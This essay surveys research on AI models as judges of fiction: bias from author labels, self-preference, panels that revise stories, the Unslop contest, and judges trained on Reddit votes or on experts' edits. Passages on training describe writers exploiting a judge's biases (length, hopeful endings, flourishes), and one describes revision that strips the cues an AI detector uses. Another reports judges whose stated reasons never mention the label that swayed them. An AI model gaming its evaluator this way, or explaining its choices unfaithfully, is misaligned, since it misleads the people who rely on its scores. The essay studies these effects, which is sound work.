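In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same dull story 99 times. A man on a crowded bus quarrels with another passenger, and two hours later a friend advises him to add a button to his overcoat. Queneau's versions include a sonnet, a Cockney monologue and a text without the letter "e". *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025; later retitled *The Human-Authorship Halo*) uses 30 of them in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a competing version based on Queneau's plainest telling and a one-line instruction, such as "Rewrite the story as a haiku."

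The judges were 556 people and 13 models, not including GPT-4. They read the two versions and chose the one that better matched the style. Some people saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels with the names Queneau and GPT-4 swapped. The models judged under the same three conditions. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
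|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The texts were the same in every condition, so the last column measures attribution bias. The bias was two and a half times as large in the models as in people, and all 13 models exceeded the human average. The experiment can't separate a penalty for the machine label from a bonus for the human label, because every labeled pair contained both.

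### The judges' preferences without labels

Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version about half the time, and people chose it slightly more often. The models therefore didn't show the strong preference for machine stories that Tutone's judge did. One reason may be the question they were asked, since a judge can find a text more enjoyable or better written and still think it a poor sonnet. The human texts were also by a celebrated experimental writer, whereas Tutone's came from a Reddit forum. Some models may have recognized Queneau's book and so known who wrote the human texts even without labels.

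The models had strong preferences within individual styles, but these canceled out across the 30 styles to produce the even split. They chose GPT-4's haiku 92 percent of the time and its version full of hesitation 0 percent of the time. For science fiction, they chose GPT-4's version 79 percent of the time, while people were evenly divided. GPT-4 had moved the bus story to a space station and given the man a "space jacket", while Queneau's version has a Martian and invented words such as "vrxtz". The models' choice could reflect a taste for conventional prose, but the result was reversed for the telegraphic style, where people chose GPT-4's version 56 percent of the time and models chose it 18 percent of the time.

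Outside fiction, model judges can favor human writing even when they aren't told who wrote it. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave essays by people and by AI almost identical average marks, 66.2 and 66.4. The model graders generally gave the AI essays lower marks than the human essays.

Haverals and Martin ran a second experiment in which 14 models, the original 13 and GPT-4, each wrote all 30 versions and judged all the models' versions against Queneau's. Without labels, they chose the machine's version 54.5 percent of the time. This fell to 39.9 percent with correct labels and rose to 65.7 percent with swapped ones. Correct labels therefore turned a slight preference for machine writing into a clear preference for Queneau's.

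### How much depends on Queneau's name

The original labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", weren't evenly matched. The instructions also introduced the task as a transformation of Queneau's story, so a judge had some reason to expect Queneau's own version to be the better example of the style. It would be sensible for a judge to use that clue, even if the researchers wanted to measure something else.

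They therefore repeated the first experiment on the models with other labels.

| Labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau and GPT-4 by name | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |

Haverals and Martin call these effects comparable in size, but the neutral labels removed about a third of the original bias. The remaining bias is still large, and even an imaginary award didn't make the AI label an advantage. They didn't test people with the neutral labels, so the finding that models are two and a half times as biased as people applies only to the original labels. With neutral labels, the gap could be larger or smaller.

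### Reasons that changed with the labels

The models also explained their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science fiction words when the labels were correct. When the labels were swapped, it called the same words excessive and preferred GPT-4's "realistic details".

The version without the letter "e" is useful because anyone can check whether it follows the rule. GPT-4 broke the rule nine times, and Queneau's translator never did. The models chose GPT-4's faulty version 29 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 64 percent when it was labeled as human. People chose it less often under the human label, with their share falling from 39 percent to 18 percent. Although each figure comes from fewer than 40 choices, the models were clearly not checking for the letter "e".

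In the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed 32.5 percent of the verdicts. Haverals and Martin had three other models sort the judges' explanations by the kind of argument they made, after checking the method against human coders. When a judge discussed vocabulary under both sets of labels, its argument switched to favor the other text 31 percent of the time. Arguments about clarity switched only 9 percent of the time, and those about originality 13 percent. Judges tended to find the machine texts clearer and Queneau's more original regardless of the labels.

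Language model judges may still favor polished prose for its clarity, even when told that a machine wrote it. The evidence is indirect because it comes from explanations the models wrote after choosing.

### Identical stories with three kinds of author

Queneau's exercises are unusual texts, and matching a style isn't the same as writing a good story. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) asked more directly about quality in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, published in the journal *Information*. They had ChatGPT write three Italian children's stories in the manner of Roald Dahl. Four models then filled in a questionnaire about each story after being told that its author was a person, an AI, or both together. Each model completed it 100 times for each combination of story and label, for a total of 3,600 questionnaires.

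| Question | Person | Person and AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it beautiful? (1 to 7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Is it exciting? (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could it win a literary prize? (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should schools teach it? (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

Telling the judge that a story had joint authorship lowered its ratings for beauty and excitement only slightly, but lowered its rated chances of winning a prize about half as much as telling the judge that an AI wrote it. The prize ratings are the hardest to interpret, because a judge that rates a story as excellent might still predict that a prize jury would reject it for being machine-written, and that prediction could well be right. The beauty ratings are better evidence of bias in the judge's own verdict, and they show a smaller effect.

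The effect of the author label varied a great deal between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the stories 5.95 for beauty when told a human wrote them and 5.02 when told an AI did, while GPT-4o mini's ratings were 6.33 and 6.24. Labels made little difference to the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a story contained violence, perhaps because those answers depend less on taste.

The 3,600 questionnaires give precise averages, but they cover only three stories. The prompt also repeated the author label before several groups of questions, which may have given the label more weight than a single mention would. The study had no unlabeled version, so it can't show whether the human label raised the ratings or the AI label lowered them. It also had no human readers for comparison.

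### Labels on stories that people wrote

Some of these judges might have accepted a machine label more readily because the text did read like a machine's. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) avoided this problem by using 100 pairs of human-written stories from *LitBench*. They labeled one story in each pair as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, then swapped the labels.

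GPT-4o chose the first story 78 percent of the time when the story was labeled as human-written and 62 percent when it was labeled as machine-written. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83 and 61 percent. Neither model ever mentioned the labels when explaining a choice, so reading a judge's reasons would not reveal the bias.

Labels that had nothing to do with machines also changed the verdicts. GPT-4o chose the first story 77 percent of the time when it was labeled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, and 61 percent when the dates were swapped. That 16-point shift is as large as the one for human and machine labels. The judges may therefore be sensitive to almost any information about a text's origin, as well as prejudiced against machines in particular. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn the prejudice from human writing about AI, or learn to defer to people during post-training,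 but they didn't test either idea.

A machine label doesn't always lower a score. Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference when judges rated unlabeled lists of story constraints. They then paired lists that a judge had rated about equally, and presented each list once as "your own selection" and once as the choice of "another language model". Lists scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labeled "your own selection", regardless of who had really chosen them. Although both labels describe a machine's work, most judges gave lists labeled "your own selection" higher scores than they had given them without a label. GPT-5.5 barely changed its scores for lists labeled as its own and lowered them for lists labeled as another model's.

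A judge can have almost no preference for its own work until someone tells it which work is its own. This test didn't label any text as human-written, so it can't show whether these judges would rank a person's work above or below their own.

### The "published" and "rejected" test

Information about an author's career may have a similar effect. *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, a novelist's blog post, describes asking a model to grade a piece of writing from 0 (unsolicited manuscripts) to 100 (a classic). The prompt describes the writer as someone "we have published 14 times". According to the post, changing "published" to "rejected" can move the grade of a short piece by 20 to 60 points.

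This is very weak evidence. The post doesn't list the pieces, the grades or the number of attempts, and a model can give different grades to the same prompt. Its one detailed example is the novelist's own 450,000-word book, which Gemini 3 graded 87 in one run and 35 in another. But the first prompt didn't mention any earlier publications, so the example compared no history with 14 rejections. The prompt may also have hinted at the answer the user wanted. The test is about reputation, not machine authorship, so at most it suggests that labels can matter for whole novels as well as short passages. It would be easy to repeat the test with many manuscripts and several runs of each prompt.

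### How a judge can have both preferences

A judge's choice can depend on both the prose and the label. Suppose the label multiplies or divides the judge's odds of choosing the machine's text by a fixed amount k:

odds with correct labels = odds without labels / k

odds with swapped labels = odds without labels × k

For the 13 models in Haverals and Martin's first experiment, k is about 2.05, the square root of the odds ratio between swapped and correct labels. With this value, the simple model predicts that the judges choose GPT-4's version 32 percent of the time with correct labels and 67 percent with swapped ones. The actual figures were fairly close, at 30 and 64 percent.

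Suppose a judge prefers the machine's story in two out of three unlabeled pairs, or odds of 2. Correct labels would divide those odds by 2.05, giving 0.98, so the judge would choose the machine's story 49 percent of the time. It would look neutral even though it prefers the machine's prose and is biased against the machine's label. Swapped labels would raise the share to 80 percent.

The label's effect varies with the text. Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 67 points for the Cockney version and hardly at all for the hesitant one, which they almost never chose under any label. A label probably matters most when it's unclear which text is better, as is often the case with stories.

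### Comparing blind and labeled studies

A labeled study can't show on its own which prose a judge prefers, because a judge that picks the human story when it can see who wrote each one may be responding only to the label. A blind study removes that influence but can't show what the same judge will do when a prompt names the author. Tutone's blind result and Rospocher and colleagues' labeled result therefore don't conflict.

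Labels influence people too, so comparisons between judges and readers can mislead if only the readers know who wrote each text. The judge may then seem to like machine prose more than the readers do, even when their tastes are identical. The safest design is to show both groups every text without a label, with a human label and with a machine label. Haverals and Martin came close to this, but they asked about style. None of these studies has done the same with ordinary stories and asked about quality.

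A judge may still be able to tell who wrote a text when the labels are removed. The model judges of the five-sentence stories could usually tell which ones a machine had written, yet still preferred those stories. Perhaps they don't consider authorship unless the prompt mentions it, or perhaps their own guess affects their scores less than an explicit label does. A researcher could test this by asking a judge to guess the author before scoring in one condition and after scoring in another.

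## Stories selected or trained to please model judges, and judges trained on readers' choices

A model judge's taste has more influence when a writing system uses the judge's scores to select drafts or train the writer. Two cases from 2026 show what happened when models or people picked the stories. Two other projects tried to improve the judge's taste, one by training it on readers' votes and the other by training it on experts' edits.

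### Six stories revised by a panel of models

In February 2026, Lech Mazur, whose short-story benchmark Epoch AI tracks, posted six stories he described as close to the best AI could then write. A panel of leading models had revised each one through hundreds of edits, ratings, comparisons and debates. Models outside the panel also rated the stories highly.

One reader replied that the stories were "super LLM-y in a bad way", and asked whether "best" meant anything more than a high rating from other models. Mazur agreed that these were the kinds of stories that models rate highest. He explained that each story had to include ten specified elements, which "almost never leads to stories a human would enjoy". He thought the model panel's ratings worked fine for refining content and style within that limit.

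The ten elements probably explain some of the awkwardness. But Mazur also found that models don't rate unconstrained stories any higher. If the constraint ruins a story for people but makes no difference to models, the models' ratings fail to capture something readers care about. Approval from models outside the panel doesn't prove the stories are good either, since judges from different companies often share tastes.

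This evidence is weak because the complaint came from a single reader who knew that models had written the stories, and nobody compared the finished versions with the first drafts. The panel may have improved stories that were even worse at first. Showing readers both versions without labels would test whether it did.

Mazur also ran panel-revised stories through Pangram, an AI detector. It rated each of six earlier stories as at most 55 percent machine-written, and it rated one of the February stories as entirely human after further revision. Replacing the em dashes alone lowered another story's rating from 62 percent to below 50. Repeated revision can apparently remove the cues that a detector uses while leaving those that bother a reader.

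### A contest with human judges

The Unslop contest, run by a company called Hyperstition, asked for machine-written short stories that people would think were good. Entrants could design any system of instructions but couldn't write or edit a word of the story, which had to be 500 to 10,000 words long.

*Machining Friction*, an essay by a semifinalist, describes the early stages of the contest. Applicants showed earlier work and explained what was wrong with AI fiction and how they would fix it. The organizers cut a hundred people in the first round and more in a second, then gave the rest until April 30 to produce a story. The *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists a dozen files from that stage and six finalists' stories dated June 6.

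The winner, "The June", is about someone who receives a medal for a life spent preserving feeling. Its opening includes the line "That night I lay down in the dark and ate the day." The literary blogger Henry Oliver quotes this line in *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*. His first impression was that the results were not slop but, like much human fiction, "not especially good" either. He also quotes Branwen, who helped write up the results. Branwen didn't regret the time spent on the best entries and thought that careful editing could make them worth rereading.

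Oliver reports that ChatGPT's response was more favorable and that it rated the work "very highly", which fitted his earlier prediction that AI would have its own taste. This is an anecdote, since he gives no scores and doesn't say what he asked. ChatGPT might have rated the losing stories just as highly.

Other readers were harsher than Oliver. In a thread titled *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results* on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, one commenter gave up a third of the way through the winner because of its metaphors. Another found that most of the effort had gone into description and very little into the situation. These readers chose to comment, and they knew that a machine had written the story, which tends to lower people's ratings.

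People made the final choices in the contest, but models made some of the earlier ones. D. Bohdan, a finalist, had a model generate many ideas, rank them and keep the best. Another entrant relied on human taste instead, and describes in *Notes on building a fiction machine* running a finished system six times, judging two of the stories good and submitting a favorite. The contest's results therefore reflect a mixture of human and model taste, and can't show what either would have produced alone.

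Branwen noticed that many of the stories could be read as allegories about chatbots that lack autonomy, even when they were about a debt collector or an elf. Most of the judges had missed this while reading the semifinalists. At least one Hacker News reader couldn't find the supposed moral in "The Tallyman", the debt collector story, and suspected that the person interpreting it was the one obsessed. If Branwen is right, the human judges missed a repetition that was visible only across the set, and a model judge scoring one story at a time would miss it too.

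A better comparison would be easy to run because the six finalists' stories are public. Researchers could have several model judges rank the stories without access to the contest's result, then compare their rankings with the contest's.

### How a small bias grows

Mazur's panel and the contest selected and revised stories, but they didn't train a writing model. Training on a judge's scores can have a larger effect because it changes everything the model writes afterward. A bias too small to notice in any one verdict can then affect nearly every story.

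A judge's bias can start in its training data. Fein and colleagues found that when they paired Reddit stories by popularity, the more popular story was also the longer one 65 percent of the time. Although the shorter story won in about a third of pairs, a reward model they trained on such pairs strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Length is easier for a model to detect than a good plot, so a judge can reduce its errors quickly by relying on length.

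The writing model then learns from the judge's scores. Suppose a reward model gives hopeful endings 0.3 points more than equally good bleak ones. Under the loss described at the start, a gap of 0.3 means that the judge expects people to prefer the hopeful version 57 percent of the time, since σ(0.3) = 0.57. In the ideal case, a round of training changes the writer's odds of producing a hopeful ending like this:

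new odds = old odds × exp(0.3 / β)

As before, β measures how strongly training holds the writer to its previous habits. If β is 1, each round multiplies the odds of a hopeful ending by 1.35. The table shows the results for a writer that initially gives half its stories hopeful endings, with each round starting where the last one finished.

| Rounds of training | Odds of a hopeful ending | Share of stories |
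|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 10 | 20 | 95% |
| 20 | 403 | 99.8% |

The judge's bias stays at 0.3 points throughout, but the writer keeps changing because every round rewards it again for the same thing. Setting β to 0.1, which holds the writer less tightly to its starting model, produces the ten-round figure in a single round.

Real quality would spread in the same way if the judge could detect it. But some traits are much easier to produce than others, and the easy ones are likely to spread first. A writer can add a hopeful last paragraph to any story, while a better plot has to be different each time.

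Once a writing model gives every story a hopeful ending, it can't make such endings any more frequent, but it can keep making stories longer and adding metaphors. If readers preferred a 600-word story to a 500-word one, a judge trained on their choice may learn that longer is better and keep raising its score up to 3,000 words and beyond, even though the choice doesn't show whether those readers would prefer a story that long.

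Revision can produce a similar drift without any training. Suppose a panel considers 150 edits that each add a flourish to a story and 150 that each remove one. If it accepts 57 percent of the additions and 43 percent of the removals, the story ends up with about 21 more flourishes (85.5 added minus 64.5 removed), even though the panel rejected nearly half of the additions.

These calculations are idealized. In practice, developers combine several rewards, stop training early and look at the results, and any of these can interrupt the process. Heilig conjectures that a similar process went uninterrupted in GPT-5's training and led it to favor showy imagery.

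### Judges trained on Reddit votes

If the judge's preferences are the problem, developers could train it on readers' choices. Fein and colleagues did this with LitBench, whose stories come from the same Reddit forum as Tutone's. Readers there vote for the stories they like, which produces a huge amount of free preference data.

Raw votes are a poor guide to quality, so the researchers kept only stories with at least ten votes, and only pairs in which the totals differed by at least 25 percent. They used a pair only if the more popular story was posted later, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. They also removed pairs until the longer story was no more likely to have more votes than the shorter one. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

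Untrained judges agreed with the votes 58 to 73 percent of the time, with the small Llama 3.1 8B scoring lowest and Claude 3.7 Sonnet highest. The best trained judges, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reached 78 percent. Teaching a judge to write out its reasons first, using explanations by GPT-4.1, lowered its accuracy to 72 percent.

The filtering mattered more than the quantity of data. A small Llama model trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction leveled off at 70 percent, and this was the judge that strongly preferred longer stories. Developers can therefore correct for a bias if they know about it and can measure it. Fein and colleagues corrected only for length, but the same method might work for ornate vocabulary or stock names, for example by removing pairs until the more ornate story wins only half the time.

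The votes also reflect the tastes of one forum. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke. In one pair, a story in which Satan murders God and smears the blood on the walls of an asylum lost to a very short one about a singer. She parts the velvet curtains, fills a hall with her voice and bows to thunderous applause, then shampoos her hair.

A second analysis used software to find features that predicted the votes. Readers tended to favor characters' inner thoughts, witty dialogue and warm family relationships, and to mark down long explanations of an invented world. They also slightly disfavored stories that turned abruptly from despair to hope. This is weak evidence that these readers don't automatically reward an uplifting ending, though they may have objected to the abruptness. Together, the features predicted only 61 percent of the votes,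 so most of what readers wanted is still unexplained.

Because people wrote all the stories in LitBench, a judge could score 78 percent on it and still prefer machine-written stories to human ones. To test their judge on machine writing, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The trained judge picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 people recruited online compared them. These readers chose the judge's favorite 56.4 percent of the time. That is a small advantage for the best of 64 stories over the worst, and it suggests that much of what the judge learned from Reddit didn't apply to machine-written stories. The stories may also have been too similar for readers to have a strong preference.

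### Judges trained on experts' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, used experts' edits rather than votes between stories. A vote between two stories on the same premise doesn't show which of their many differences mattered, and both stories may be bad. An edit is more informative because the original and the revision share most of their words, and the differences are what an expert wanted to change.

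Their training data came from an earlier project in which graduate students of creative writing had edited 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, making about eight changes to each. The editors cut clichés, purple prose and needless explanation, and scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after. The researchers trained several judges on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs. The best was a small model called ModernBERT, which learned to choose the edited version and to predict the scores.

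They then assembled five collections of paired texts and tested how often various judges chose the text that people had preferred. Fein and colleagues later ran their own judge on the same collections, so the two repairs can be compared directly. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; random guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Human or machine text | Long stories, human and machine | Edited paragraphs | Two human writers | Public votes on chatbot answers |
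|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| Trained on Reddit votes | 50.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 66.8 | 53.8 |
| Trained on experts' edits | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 |

The first column shows one of the clearest preferences for machine text in these experiments. Experts favored the human text, but GPT-4o chose the machine's in 92.5 percent of about 1,100 pairs. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1 also chose the machine's text more than two thirds of the time. In one example, a model chose a machine's paragraph over one by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022. It called the machine's version smoother and more poignant, and Ernaux's descriptions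 literal.

But o3 chose the human text in two thirds of the pairs, and Skywork, which had no special training on literary prose, chose it in nine tenths. So even among judges from 2025 or earlier, some preferred human text. GPT-4o's score rose from 7.5 to 39.5 percent when the prompt included five examples of correct verdicts.

### Better taste or better detection

The judge trained on experts' edits scored 99.8 percent in that first column, but this doesn't show that it can recognize good writing. Pangram, which detects machine text and doesn't assess quality, scored 100 percent. The human text was the right answer every time, so a judge could get a perfect score by recognizing machine prose and voting against it, which would replace a bias toward machine prose with a bias against it.

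The other columns are better evidence. Pangram did little better than guessing on the edited paragraphs and slightly worse than guessing when people had written both texts. The edit-trained judge scored 72.6 and 67.3 percent on these, so it had learned something about writing besides who produced it. Without the first column, its average falls from 74.3 to 67.9 percent, while o3 averages 63.5 and GPT-4o 49.3. The 4.4-point lead over o3 is much less impressive than the headline figure, and it comes mostly from edited paragraphs of the same kind that the judge trained on.

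Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested how single edits affected the judge's scores. They undid all of an expert's changes to a paragraph, then restored them one at a time, scoring each intermediate version. The median score rose by about 0.2 points with every edit. The judge's training data included only untouched and fully edited paragraphs, so it hadn't memorized this sequence.

This is the closest either project came to showing that a judge favored formulaic prose less. The experts mostly removed formulaic writing, and the judge rewarded its removal. The result can't show which removals influenced the judge, because the edits dealt with clichés, padding and clumsy sentences together. The paragraphs were also no longer than 400 words, so a judge could learn about purple prose from them but hardly anything about stale plots or tidy endings.

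The evidence that training on Reddit votes reduces a judge's preference for machine writing is weaker. The trained judge picked the human text half the time, so it had no overall preference for machine writing, which is much better than GPT-4o. But Fein and colleagues didn't report how the same Llama model behaved on those pairs before training, so the result may not come from training on the votes. That training made the judge agree with Reddit readers more often but didn't teach it to penalize clichés, and it chose the experts' edited paragraphs slightly less than half the time.

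### Choosing the best of twenty drafts

A good judge should also help improve a writer's work. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and a large Llama model to find weak phrases in a draft and rewrite them. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy, they generated 20 edited versions and discarded any that their judge scored below the original. Nine professional writers, who did not see the scores, then ranked the original, a random edited version and the edited version the judge scored highest.

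The favorite had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits. The writers' preferences matched the judge's 66 percent of the time overall. The gap between two versions' scores gives some indication of how far to trust them, since an individual writer agreed with the judge only 55 percent of the time when the gap was within half a point, but 80 percent of the time when it was more than three points.

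Mazur's panel and this judge both filtered revised text, but practiced writers liked what this judge selected. The comparison is loose, because Mazur's panel worked on whole stories with ten required elements and the only evidence against it is one reader's complaint. Twenty drafts also allow little selection compared with hundreds of rounds. A weakness in the judge may not show until a writing system has had many more chances to exploit it, and Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that repeated revision against a model's feedback can lead to such exploitation.

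### Whose taste the judge learns

The nine writers came from leading US graduate programs in creative writing, much like the people who had edited the training data, so their approval shows that the judge learned that community's taste. This helped little in predicting the public's choices between chatbot answers, where the edit-trained judge scored 51 percent, below GPT-4o's 55.4 percent (last column of the table). Those votes are noisy, and many people were probably voting on whether an answer was useful. Still, because expert and general readers prefer different writing, a judge trained on one group should not be expected to satisfy both.

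In a later version of their judge, Chakrabarty and colleagues set its taste even more directly. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by graduate students, each scored 7.5. Nobody had rated these paragraphs individually. The new judge gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompt was short. When the prompt supplied detailed content, the best models reached about 7.0, and graduate students writing from the same material got 8.6.

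The researchers conclude that even with good material the models were far behind trained writers. That may be true, but this judge was trained on scores that put prizewinners at the top by definition. The five authors also came from the same collection that supplied the test. The median of 8.9 pools all 50 texts by award-winning authors, so it doesn't show how the judge scored writers it had not been trained on.

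Neither project used its judge to train a writer, so both repairs are untested in training, where a small bias would matter most. The calculation about hopeful endings applies to these judges too. A writer trained for long enough on the Reddit judge might end every story with a punchline, and one trained on the experts' edits might cut its prose until every story read as if it came from the same graduate writing workshop.
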